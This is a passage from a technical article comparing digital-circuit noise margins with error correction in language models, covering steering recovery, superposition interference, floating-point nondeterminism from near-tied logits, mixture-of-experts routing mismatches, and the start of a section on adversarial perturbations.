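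This asymmetry involves more than the layers. Once a model has written a false word, that word becomes part of its input at the next step and can lead the model to continue the error, even if the layers don't preserve the disturbed activation.

### Models that return to the topic

Steering is a harsher test than a single disturbance because it continues for as long as the model writes. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, gave five models 38 requests for explanations, on topics from mathematics to housekeeping. While a model answered, they boosted an unrelated autoencoder feature at every token. They set the strength of the boost so that first attempts at an answer averaged about 30 out of 100, as scored by another language model.

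In one example, Llama-3.3-70B answered a question about how to calculate a probability while a feature for body positions was boosted. It began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75, though the second still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

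With steering, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its responses and improved its answer in 3.8%. The four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, improved theirs in less than 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 responses. Recovery was most common in a narrow range just below the calibrated strength, because weak steering had little effect on the answer and strong steering made the text incoherent.

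A restart could mean that later layers detected the disturbed activation, but the off-topic text the model had already written could also have triggered it. To distinguish these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic beginnings to the same model without steering. The model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% under steering. About 95% of these restarts led to a better answer, compared with about half under steering. The text alone was therefore enough to cause a restart, and the disturbance made recovery harder.

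This is closer to rereading a garbled message and sending it again than to a restoring gate, because the error has already reached the output by the time the model corrects it. The 3.8% also doesn't measure how often layers pull an activation back, because McKenzie and colleagues counted only explicit restarts in the model's output. They would have missed any disturbance that the layers removed without one.

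Later layers may often counteract a disturbance without this showing in the output. Patrawala and colleagues point out that steering often needs a feature to be far stronger than it ever is in natural text. Templeton and colleagues, for example, used up to ten times a feature's highest observed value. One possible reason is that the next layer cancels part of a weaker push. In Patrawala and colleagues' own tests, the correction began to weaken once they amplified the earlier layer's addition more than twofold, so this protection would have a limit.

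Llama-3.3-70B stayed on topic after a restart even with the steering still on, which is harder to explain. McKenzie and colleagues compared continuations from three starting points. With no earlier text, the steered model's continuation scored 8.7 out of 100 for relevance. When it continued from an on-topic passage written without steering, the score was 30.4. The text it had actually written after correcting itself scored 54.5. Having on-topic text in the context thus accounts for about half of the improvement from 8.7 to 54.5. The rest might come from later layers opposing the push, or the words of the correction might direct the model to the question more strongly than an ordinary on-topic passage does.

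## Error correction when many features share the same dimensions

Researchers caused the disturbances in those experiments on purpose. In a network that uses superposition, ordinary text causes them too, because each active feature slightly changes the reading of every feature whose direction overlaps with its own.

### Noise from the other features

Suppose a model has 100,000 features in a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, and every feature direction is random and has length one. Two such directions typically overlap by 1/√4,096, or 1/64. Measuring the French feature by taking the activation's component along the French direction therefore also picks up about 1/64 of the strength of each other active feature, with a random sign.

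If 64 other features are active at strength 1, their contributions partly cancel, and the typical total is

√64 × 1/64 = 0.125

An inactive French feature might then read 0.1 or −0.15 instead of 0. If the cut-off is 0.5, the noise must be four times its typical size to switch the feature on falsely. If the noise follows a bell curve, this happens to about 3 in every 100,000 inactive features, and the model has nearly 100,000 of them, so about three switch on falsely on each input.

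The number of active features has a steep effect on the error rate:

| Active features | Typical disturbance | Features falsely on |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.09 | one in about 1,300 inputs |
| 64 | 0.125 | 3 per input |
| 128 | 0.18 | 230 per input |
| 300 | 0.27 | 3,200 per input |

Templeton and colleagues found nearly 300 active features on an average token in Claude 3 Sonnet. The last row shows how quickly interference could become a problem, but it isn't a prediction for Sonnet, because the model's width isn't public and its features vary in strength.

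A higher cut-off helps because inactive features far outnumber active ones. With 64 active features and a cut-off of 0.6, the reader makes a false detection on about one input in 12 and misses an active feature on about one input in 23. However, a higher cut-off also makes features present at moderate strength easier to miss.

Choosing better directions would hardly reduce the interference between features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews a bound that implies 100,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions must have a typical overlap of at least 0.0153, only 2% below the value for random directions. Trained networks don't achieve even that small improvement. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) examined 40 sets of directions, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from a model's MLP weights. Even with the best linear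 reader, all of them had more interference than random directions would, by up to 20% in mean square. The excess was under 1% for autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy of a model, so most of the excess in trained models must reflect what they had learned.

One likely reason is that related concepts have overlapping directions. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compared 33 concept directions in Gemma-2-9B, 210 of the 528 pairs overlapped by 0.1 or more. Part of this overlap may come from the method, which measured every natural language and programming language against English text. If French and Spanish overlap by 0.1, a component that reads the French feature picks up about six times as much interference from Spanish as from a feature with a random direction.

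There are some collisions that no decoder can undo. Shi and colleagues place three feature directions in a plane, 120° apart, so that each has an overlap of −0.5 with the other two. When one feature is active at strength 1, the readouts for the other two are −0.5, and a decoder that sets negative values to zero recovers all three strengths exactly. But when all three are equally active, their directions add up to zero and the activation is the same as if none were active, so superposition works only if such combinations are rare.

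### Computing with noisy features

Interference is a bigger problem if a network computes with its features while they are in superposition, because each layer then passes its errors to the next. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) analyse this for networks that compute the AND of two features, such as "French" and "formal". The neurons in these networks use the ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero. One neuron can compute one AND, since ReLU(x + y − 1) is 1 when x and y are both 1, and 0 when either is 0.

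Giving each pair of a thousand features its own neuron would take about 500,000 neurons. Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features and make it active when at least two features in that subset are on. To check whether "French" and "formal" are both on, one averages the neurons connected to both. Other active features set off some of the same neurons, but only a few as long as most features are off.

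The analysis uses a definition that resembles a circuit's voltage levels. A feature has error ε if some linear reading of the activation is always within ε of 1 when the feature is present and within ε of 0 when it is absent. If ε is 0.2, readings between 0.2 and 0.8 never occur. A more common definition requires only that readings for present and absent features fall on opposite sides of a threshold. Like the single-threshold rule for gates, this leaves no margin, so readings can lie arbitrarily close to the threshold, and a layer with limited gain can't turn them into clearly separated outputs.

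(Hänni and colleagues go further and state that a single layer may be unable to separate the AND of two such features at all. That seems too strong. Three ReLU neurons can compute the smaller of two readings, which is above the threshold exactly when both are. But the result still has no margin.)

Without correction, the errors in this construction can grow exponentially with depth. If each layer tripled an error of 0.01, four layers would raise it to 0.81, and nobody could tell on from off. Hänni and colleagues therefore put a correction layer after each layer of ANDs. Its basic element is

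round(x) = 3 · [ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3)]

which is 0 for any x below 1/3, 1 for any x above 2/3, and has a slope of 3 in between. This is the transfer curve of a restoring gate with noise margins of 1/3. The corrected features still overlap, so the error settles at a level set by that overlap, much as the error in a chain of gates settles at a small value above zero.

Rounding each of 100,000 features separately would take 200,000 neurons, which would defeat the purpose of superposition. The correction layer instead spreads each feature over a random set of neurons, applies a staircase version of the same curve to every neuron, and averages the results. This works for very wide networks, but not necessarily for networks of practical size. With 4,096 neurons and 100,000 features, 16 of them active, each neuron would serve about 390 features. Each feature would contribute a reading error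 of about 0.06, for a typical total of 1.2. The staircase can remove only errors below a third. Shi and colleagues point out that the argument for deep networks is a proof sketch.

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit prevent errors from building up with a different construction, which recovers the features exactly and re-encodes them at each stage. Both constructions therefore rely on repeated error correction for deep computation. This doesn't prove that every network needs it, and a calculation only a few layers deep might tolerate the noise.

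A language model could hardly round every feature to 0 or 1, since its predictions depend on how strong its features are. Hänni and colleagues also describe a gentler filter, intended for sparse autoencoders, which sets readings smaller than ε to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. A network using this filter would restore inactive features to zero but would not correct errors in active ones. This might be enough, because in the example with 64 active features, the other 99,936 should all read zero.

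Training doesn't reliably produce shared computation, even in small networks. Shi and colleagues describe three studies in which networks had to apply a ReLU to 100 separate features using only 50 neurons. In the first, the network did better than one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which looked like computation in superposition. The second study traced this advantage to an unintended mixing of the features in the task, and the advantage disappeared when the mixing was removed. The third used the unmixed task and varied the penalty for errors. With squared errors, the network still handled half the features and dropped the others. When errors were raised to the fourth power, which gives large errors more weight, it shared its neurons, using five to seven for each feature.

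### Feature directions and their mixtures

A push along the French direction greatly changes one feature's reading. A push of the same length in an arbitrary direction slightly changes thousands of readings, as interference does. Error correction should preserve the first change and remove the second. Shrinking every disturbance equally wouldn't achieve this because it would weaken the first as much as the second, which is also why resistors alone can't restore a voltage.

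Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call this selective treatment feature-specific error correction, and they tested for it by comparing pushes along single directions with pushes along mixtures of two. If each feature has its own threshold, a push split evenly between "wealth" and "gender" gives each direction only 0.71 of its length, so it should need to be longer than a push along one direction to have an effect.

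They measured the plateau-breaking angle, the smallest rotation of an early activation at which the change near the end of the model exceeds a set level. For each pair of directions, that level was half the largest change that both directions could produce on their own. They repeated the measurement for mixtures of the two in different proportions.

Let x and y be the sizes of the push along the two directions, each measured in units of the push that breaks the plateau by itself. The mixtures that just break the plateau lie close to a superellipse, a curve of the form

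x^p + y^p = 1

If p is 2, the curve is a circle, and a push along a mixture of the two directions breaks the plateau at the same length as a push along one. As p increases, the curve approaches a square, where a push along one direction doesn't affect the other. To break the plateau, an even mixture has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as long as a push along one direction, which gives the last column below.

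| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Extra length for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3% |
| Differences between unrelated texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 1% |
| Greatest variation | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 0.5% |
| Fully independent thresholds | infinite | | 41% |

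The contrastive directions are average differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They cover 14 general concepts, ten natural languages including French, and nine programming languages. MELBO searches without labels for directions along which perturbing the activations changes a later layer most. The strictest control averages differences between unrelated texts, so its directions have the statistics of real activations but no shared concept.

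The contrastive result is the strongest. Its median is 2.30, so some high values raise the mean, but its interval is well separated from all three controls. The MELBO interval overlaps with the controls.

The value of 2 matters because a response with p = 2 depends on a weighted sum of squares, which can't single out more directions than there are dimensions. For a push of length one in the plane of the three directions at 120°, the squares of its components along those directions always add up to 1.5, so with equal weights the response is the same whichever way the push points. Unequal weights would make the response strongest along one line and weakest at right angles to it, which still wouldn't single out all three features. With p above 2, one large component counts for more than several small ones with the same sum of squares, and this limit no longer applies.

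The contrastive result also held in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families. The mean p stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across these models and across different layers, text sources and ways of measuring the response. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

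They could not check whether these directions were the model's true features, so they repeated the test on a small network whose features they knew. It receives 4,096 to 16,384 features, two of which are on, and uses 1,024 neurons to remove random noise from them. Each neuron's response is flat near zero, steep further out and flat again at the extremes, somewhat like a gate's transfer curve. Along the true feature directions, the exponent p was between 3 and 3.4. Along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones, it fell to 2.3–2.6. If the contrastive directions are only roughly right, the exponent for the language models' features could therefore be considerably higher than 2.42. The comparison is loose, though, because the small network has two layers, features that are only on or off, and an unusual activation function.

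Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also consider explanations that don't involve correcting individual features. Plateaus might reflect a general robustness the model learned in training. In that case, p above 2 would still show that the model treats some directions differently from their mixtures, but not that it does so to remove interference. Alternatively, natural activations might lie on a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the whole space, and later layers might return displaced activations to it. A direction that separates real texts could run along this surface while a mixture of two such directions leaves it. This might produce the same result without a separate threshold for each feature.

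A high exponent p does not establish that a direction is a feature. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest p and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features. Researchers may also be able to read a feature that the network doesn't use in its computation. Hänni and colleagues prove that a linear readout can recover the AND of every pair of features from a sufficiently wide layer with random weights, even though the network hasn't been trained to use any of them.

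### Two features and two wires

Each input wire of an SN7400 has its own noise margin of 0.4 V, so the chip can tolerate nearly 0.4 V of noise on each of two wires at once. If the wires shared their tolerance as contrastive directions do, with p at 2.42, the limit would be about 0.30 V on each. With no preference for individual wires, it would be 0.28 V. The preference measured for contrastive directions is therefore only about 15% of the way from none to full independence, compared with about a third for the small denoising network.

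These percentages may understate how well a network protects individual features, because the test adds up changes across an entire later layer. Many small changes can together break a plateau even if no single feature has switched on or off. In a denoising network with 8,192 features, a push along one feature broke the plateau at a length of about 4.2, and a push in a random direction broke it at 5.9. Spread over all the features, the random push is only about 0.07 per feature, well below the typical noise of 0.17 per feature that the network is meant to remove.

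A broken plateau therefore doesn't mean that error correction has failed. A closer counterpart to a noise margin would be the largest disturbance, applied to many features at once, that still leaves each feature's later reading on the correct side of its cut-off.

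## Near-tied scores at the model's output

The cut-off between choices is known exactly at a language model's output, whereas researchers have to infer where a feature's cut-off lies. Under the simplest rule, greedy decoding, the model outputs the token with the highest logit, so the choice changes where the two highest logits are equal. The top-two gap, the difference between those logits, measures the distance from that point. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* gives the exact condition for a change, which is that the output changes only if some lower-ranked token, not necessarily the second, has its logit rise relative to the top token's by more than the original gap between them.

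A near-tie makes the model's choice of token arbitrary, because the choice may depend on rounding errors unrelated to the text, in the last digits of the scores. Unlike in a latch, the near-tie doesn't delay the choice.

### Why the last digits vary

A logit is the result of a very large number of additions, and on a computer their order affects the sum. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps seven binary digits after the first. Between 1 and 2, the values it can represent are 1/128, or about 0.0078, apart. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the two small numbers are added first, they make 0.0043, which is more than half the gap, so adding 1 gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078. If 0.0016 and 1 are added first, the sum rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 again gives a total that rounds to 1.

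Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argues that the order of addition changes mainly because of batch size, which is the number of requests a server processes together. In a large batch, each core of the graphics processor (GPU) can add up a whole sum by itself. In a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds the partial results. A user's logits can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. Yuan and colleagues instead attribute the changes of order to the scheduling of parallel threads on the chip. The article quotes their description and points out that a GPU that multiplies the same two matrices a thousand times gets identical bits every time.

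The experiments in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) support this explanation. Each text ran twice alone, then in a batch. The two solitary runs agreed on every token. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave identical noise statistics, presumably because the software added the numbers in the same order for all three. For one model, batching changed more than half of the gaps between the top two scores at a length of 256 tokens, but none at 512. The noise is thus a small set of repeatable results that looks random only to someone who can't see the batch.

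The order in which the software adds numbers might also explain why studies disagree about the effect of batch size. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found more variation in larger batches, Yuan and colleagues found more in smaller ones, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no difference between batches of 2 and 64. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty warn that a rate of changed tokens means little without the batch size and text length.

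### No forbidden zone at the output

To find how close a near-tie must be for the top token to change, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, in float16, which keeps three more binary digits than BF16. They compared its top token when a text ran alone and when the same text ran in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%). All 62 changes occurred where the gap was below 0.05, as it was at 4.3% of the steps. The largest disturbance to any gap was 0.086, so the top token could also have changed where the gap was slightly above 0.05, but it never did.

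The model's gaps were most concentrated in this range, where a circuit designer would avoid having settled signals. Of the 32,640 steps, 1,405 had a gap below 0.05, compared with about 370 in an interval of the same width between 1 and 2.

The gap between a model's top two scores is usually larger on benchmark questions than on general text, but near-ties still occur. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports typical gaps of 4 to 19, depending on the model. About 1% of positions were within 0.1 of a tie, and about one in 10,000 were within 0.001. The number of positions fell roughly in proportion to the width of the range, as it would if the gaps were spread evenly down to zero, so the output has no forbidden zone around a tie.

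As a result, the flip rate falls roughly in proportion to the noise. (A synchronizer does much better, since its failure rate falls exponentially with settling time.) Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured the noise in three number formats, on a different GPU from the one in the test above:

| Format | Binary digits after the first | Smallest change in the gap | Change exceeded at 1 step in 1,000 | Flips in 32,640 steps |
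|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 7 | 0.0625 | 0.375 | 320 |
| float16 | 10 | 0.0078 | 0.047 | 45 |
| float32 | 23 | 0.000001 | 0.00006 | 0 |

Float16 has three more binary digits of precision than BF16, and float32 has thirteen more than float16, so the smallest change should shrink by factors of 2³ (8) and 2¹³ (8,192). The measured ratios match both predictions. From BF16 to float16, the noise also fell by a factor of eight, and the number of flips fell by a factor of seven. From float16 to float32, the typical noise fell only about 870-fold, because float32 preserves small errors that the coarser formats round away. If flips fell in proportion to noise, the 45 flips in float16 would drop to about 0.05 in float32, which is consistent with observing none.

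### Why middling probabilities move most

Systems that draw the next token at random first convert the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. With only two candidates and a gap g, the leader's probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

and a small change in g changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. If noise moves the gap by 0.1, a probability of 50% moves by 2.5 percentage points, but a probability of 99% moves by only 0.1.

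Fu and colleagues observed this in four models on four kinds of chip, running ten exam questions 50 times each. The logits varied by about the same amount whether a token was likely or unlikely. The probabilities varied noticeably only when they were between about 0.1 and 0.9, and by similar amounts across most of that range. This fits the formula, since p(1 − p) only rises from 0.16 to 0.25 and falls back to 0.16 as p goes from 0.2 to 0.8. The variation was similar across Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

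A token can have a middling probability without being nearly tied with another. If the top token has a probability of 60% and the next has 5%, their logits differ by ln(12), or about 2.5. Noise can change how often sampling picks the top token, but greedy decoding will almost certainly still choose it.

### One token changes the rest of the answer

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding. The first 102 tokens were the same every time. After "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in", 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". At 1,000 tokens, there were 80 different versions, and the most common one occurred 78 times.

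Later measurements point to the choice of token as the cause of the divergence, rather than the build-up of small errors that Yuan and colleagues suggest. In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) compared the keys and values in a batched run with those in a reference run. Keys and values are vectors that attention computes at each token and the server stores for reuse at later ones. The difference between the runs stayed level from token to token until the first flip. At the flip, in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, it jumped 41-fold for the keys and 44-fold for the values, and all later tokens then attended to a different word.

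Even a low flip rate is therefore enough to make long answers diverge. If flips occur independently, the chance that an answer contains at least one is

P(diverge) = 1 − exp(−expected flips per answer)

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty counted 197 flips in 256 answers to mathematics questions, or 0.77 per answer. The formula predicts that 54% of the answers would diverge, and 53.8% did. These answers averaged 119 tokens. At the same rate per token, an answer of 2,000 tokens would contain about 13 flips and would almost certainly diverge.

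Reasoning models are especially exposed to this problem because they write long chains of thought before answering. Yuan and colleagues tested two reasoning models and two ordinary models in 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. With greedy decoding in BF16, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups. The standard deviation of its answer length on a given problem averaged about 9,200 tokens. Both standard deviations were zero in float32.

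The accuracy figure looks less alarming given the size of the test. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. On MATH500, with 500 problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point, even though the output text differed between set-ups for more than 90% of the problems (compared with 2.2% in float32). The flips changed many individual answers, but their effects on the overall score mostly averaged out.

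Yuan and colleagues show one of these near-ties. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, a gap of about 0.125 between their logits. In another, the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, and the model output "have". Noise had moved the gap by about 0.125, or two BF16 steps of 0.0625 each. Either word could begin a sensible sentence, so the flip changed the answer without making it wrong. A flip would matter more if one token began an answer and the other began a refusal.

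### Training for a wider gap

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty asked whether training could give a model something like a noise margin. They added a penalty to the usual training loss:

total loss = usual loss + max(0, m − gap)

The penalty is zero once the gap reaches the margin m, so it affects only near-ties. An earlier version compared the correct token with its strongest competitor, which made the problem worse. When the correct token ranked third or seventh, the penalty raised its score towards the top score and created a new near-tie.

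To set m, they measured the disturbance that is exceeded at only one step in 1,000, and doubled it. They doubled it because the leading logit could fall by that amount while the runner-up rises by the same amount. But they had measured changes in the gap itself, which already include both movements. The measured value alone would therefore cover 99.9% of disturbances, and the doubling is better understood as a safety factor. Their experiments do support it. When they varied m over a 16-fold range, doubling the measured value gave the largest reduction in the share of vulnerable steps relative to the damage to the model's predictions. The same multiple worked best in four of six models, but not in GPT-2-medium or Pythia-410M.

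In the main test, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct was trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with and without the penalty, and evaluated in BF16. The last column of the table below is the share of steps a server would have to recheck to make every answer repeatable.

| Margin m | Flips | Median gap at a flip | Largest gap at a flip | Accuracy | Steps to recheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 197 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 35.9% | 8.0% |
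| 0.375 | 177 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 34.7% | 7.8% |
| 0.75 | 139 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 33.5% | 10.0% |
| 1.5 (twice the noise) | 128 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 33.1% | 6.5% |

At the largest margin, flips fell by 35%, and the share of answers that diverged fell from 53.8% to 38.1%. The model's accuracy also fell by 2.9 percentage points. The benefit would mostly disappear in long answers, because the remaining flip rate of about 0.4% would produce about eight flips in 2,000 tokens.

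Training made flips rarer but didn't reduce the largest gap at which one could occur. The hardware noise was unchanged, and the penalty makes small gaps less common but doesn't eliminate them. The last column mostly reflects that largest gap. A single flip at a gap of 0.875 raised the third model's rechecking threshold, so neither that increase nor the fourth model's apparent improvement is reliable.

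Some near-ties are correct predictions, which helps explain the lost accuracy. Suppose "know" and "have" are equally likely to come next. A model that gives each 50% has an average prediction penalty of 0.69. With a gap of 1.5 between their scores, it would have to give one 82% and the other 18%, which raises the average penalty to 0.95. A training penalty also can't remove every near-tie. By the continuity argument in *Buridan's Principle*, the gap in an ordinary transformer must pass through zero somewhere between an activation where one token leads and one where another does.

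The improvement didn't carry over to other tasks. After training on mathematics, the model was no more decisive when it wrote Python programs, and slightly more of its answers diverged. A noise margin in a logic circuit protects a bit whatever the bit means, but this training made the model more decisive only on text like its training data. The noise margin is also sized for accidental hardware noise, which is much smaller than a disturbance deliberately chosen to change the output.

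All the training experiments used models with at most about half a billion parameters and only 200 training steps, so the tradeoff between accuracy and repeatability might be different for larger models.

### Fixing the order or rechecking the close calls

A server can prevent these flips by always adding numbers in the same order, without changing the model. Batch-invariant kernels are versions of the usual GPU programs that do this whatever the batch size. In attention, for example, the standard method splits a long sum into more or fewer pieces depending on how busy the chip is. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the pieces, so it always splits 1,000 entries into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

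With these kernels, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the time to process 1,000 requests rose from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used serving program, adopted the approach. However, a single request that needs repeatable output can slow down all the others in its batch. In an example from *LLM-42* (2026), one such request reduced the server's throughput by 56%.

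*CoRun* (2026) proposes keeping the ordinary kernels and padding every batch to a fixed shape. *Vosti* (2026) points out that, with any method, the server's scheduler and memory must also supply the same inputs each time, because adding different numbers in the same order can still give a different result.

Higher precision makes flips rare without fixing the order. Yuan and colleagues' method, LayerCast, stores a model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to float32 just before each calculation. It kept the share of diverging answers below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than running everything in float32. In Chu and colleagues' tests, though, LayerCast ran models with 7 to 14 billion parameters more than four times slower than BF16 did.

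Most of this effort is spent on steps where the token would not have changed. Chu and colleagues found that only 0.3% to 1.3% of steps flipped in five models. In the four models not trained for reasoning, the competing token was always among the top three. Their system, MarginGate, therefore runs the fast calculation first and checks the gap between the top two scores. If the gap is below a threshold, the system repeats the calculation with a fixed order of addition and uses that result to choose the token. If the token changes, the system also replaces the keys and values stored for that step, so that later tokens don't attend to a mixture of two continuations.

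The table shows the lowest tested threshold that made every test answer repeatable at a batch size of eight. The last column shows the overhead of LLM-42's method, which checks every token.

| Model | Recheck if gap is below | Steps rechecked | Added time | Added time if every token is checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 4.9% | 9% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4 | 15.1% | 24% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 18.6% | 29% | 65% |
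| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 29.2% | 50% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 16 | 49.5% | 85% | 72% |

Selective rechecking clearly saves time for the first three models but almost none for Qwen2.5-7B. For the reasoning model, it is slower than checking everything, partly because the prototype restarts generation whenever it makes a correction.

The thresholds are high because a single missed flip can change the rest of an answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the largest change in any one logit during calibration was 0.91. If the top logit fell and the second-highest rose by that much, the gap between them would shrink by about 1.8. But with a threshold of 2, 1.7% of answers were still not repeatable, so the calibration had missed the largest disturbances. A threshold that worked on every test answer might therefore still fail on a new one.

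Near-ties don't explain all the flips in the reasoning model. In about 10% of the flips, the competing token wasn't among the top 50. Chu and colleagues don't give a cause. Rounding error in the last digits would normally be far too small to raise a token from that rank, so something must sometimes have greatly amplified it.

The decision to recheck also depends on a threshold, and a gap of almost exactly 4 between the top two logits could fall on either side of it, depending on the batch. But with a gap that large, the fast and slow calculations should choose the same token, so it doesn't matter which one the system uses. The driver at Lamport's railway crossing has no threshold near which either choice is safe.

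Rechecking makes an answer repeatable but does not ensure that it is correct. If "know" and "have" are nearly tied, the second calculation always picks the same one, but its choice is no better justified than the first calculation's. Similarly, a synchronizer delivers a valid bit, but that bit could be either 0 or 1.

### Near-ties inside the model

Many large models, including the Qwen3-235B that answered questions about Feynman, make discrete choices in their layers as well as at the output. In these mixture-of-experts models, a layer has many MLP blocks, called experts, and a small router scores them for each token. Only the K highest-scoring experts run, and the layer sums their outputs, weighted by score.

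A near-tie for the last of the K expert slots can change which experts process a token. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) defines the routing margin as the difference between the scores ranked K and K + 1. The same experts run if this margin is large compared with the error, but if it is small, rounding noise can swap one expert for another and make the layer's output jump. The continuity argument for plateaus in a stack of layers doesn't hold for these models, because an output that jumps can skip the values in between.

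The size of the jump depends on K. If the weights of the chosen experts add up to 1, the lowest-weighted of four has a weight of at most a quarter, so swapping it leaves at least three-quarters of the mixture in place. In a model that uses one expert at a time, a swap replaces the layer's whole expert output. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) reports that routing changes destabilised the training of such a model.

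Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own answers, usually involves two programs. An inference engine writes the answers quickly, and a training engine processes the same text to calculate how the weights should change. The two engines hold identical weights but add numbers in different orders. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two engines' routing on answers to 2,048 mathematics problems. About 10% of the routing decisions in Qwen3-30B-A3B differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

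A year later, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found much the same in an older 24-layer model. The two engines disagreed in 3.7 layers per token on average and agreed in every layer for only 8% of tokens. Differences between the engines' output scores had a standard deviation of 0.336, compared with 0.079 in a dense model, which has no experts to choose between. In the model with experts, 1.5% of the differences exceeded 1, compared with 0.0001% in the dense model. Near-ties between experts can thus amplify rounding noise enough to change the output token, even when that token had a clear lead.

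Routing doesn't account for the whole difference. Even where the two engines agreed on routing in every layer, the standard deviation was 0.240, three times the dense model's. Yu and colleagues suggest that routing differences at earlier tokens may have carried over through attention, but they couldn't test this because almost every token came after at least one such difference.

Routing can also differ without changing the output much. Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026), in *Routing Divergence Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Influence in Same-Weight MoE Self-Distillation*, gave a model the same token in two different contexts and transferred only the effect of the changed routing. This transfer moved the output less than half as much as the change of context did, and random noise of the same size had largely the same effect. The choice of experts seems to matter most when the model is unsure. According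 to *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026), the router's choice was close to the best available on tokens where the model was confident, but rarely among the best where it was uncertain. A swap of experts caused by rounding could therefore occasionally improve the prediction.

The evidence on finished answers is weaker. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) initially found that running the same prompt in five different batches produced four different answers from a mixture-of-experts model and two from a dense one. Repeated tests did not reproduce those counts, although the mixture-of-experts models were still at least as variable as the dense ones.

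For training, Ma and colleagues record which experts the inference engine chose and make the training engine use the same ones. With this change, the two engines' outputs differed strongly on a tenth as many tokens, about the same level as for a dense model. Ginosar's rule against parallel synchronizers follows the same principle of making a choice once and reusing the result. A server can use replay to make two users' answers to the same prompt match only if it saves the routing choices from the first request and reuses them for the second.

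## Guaranteed margins against deliberately chosen disturbances

Rounding errors disturb a network's scores by accident, but someone who wants a different answer can choose the disturbance. The choice hardly matters on a wire, because noise can only raise or lower the voltage. A margin of 0.4 V therefore covers every disturbance up to that size, accidental or deliberate. A change to a 224 by 224 colour image, however, can point in 150,528 independent directions, one for each input value (224 × 224 × 3).

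### Random noise and the shortest way across

The usual measure of a change is its length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the input values. Suppose that an image lies at a distance r from a flat boundary between two classes. The shortest change that crosses the boundary heads straight for it and has length r. A random change mostly runs parallel to the boundary. In d dimensions, a random change of length s typically moves the image only s/√d towards or away from the boundary, so to reach it

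s ≈ r · √d

For the image above, √150,528 is about 388, so random noise has to be about 388 times as long as the shortest change to have about a one-in-six chance of crossing the boundary. Half of all random changes lead away from the boundary, and many of the others fall short. Noise 100 times as long as the shortest change crosses about once in 19,000 tries.

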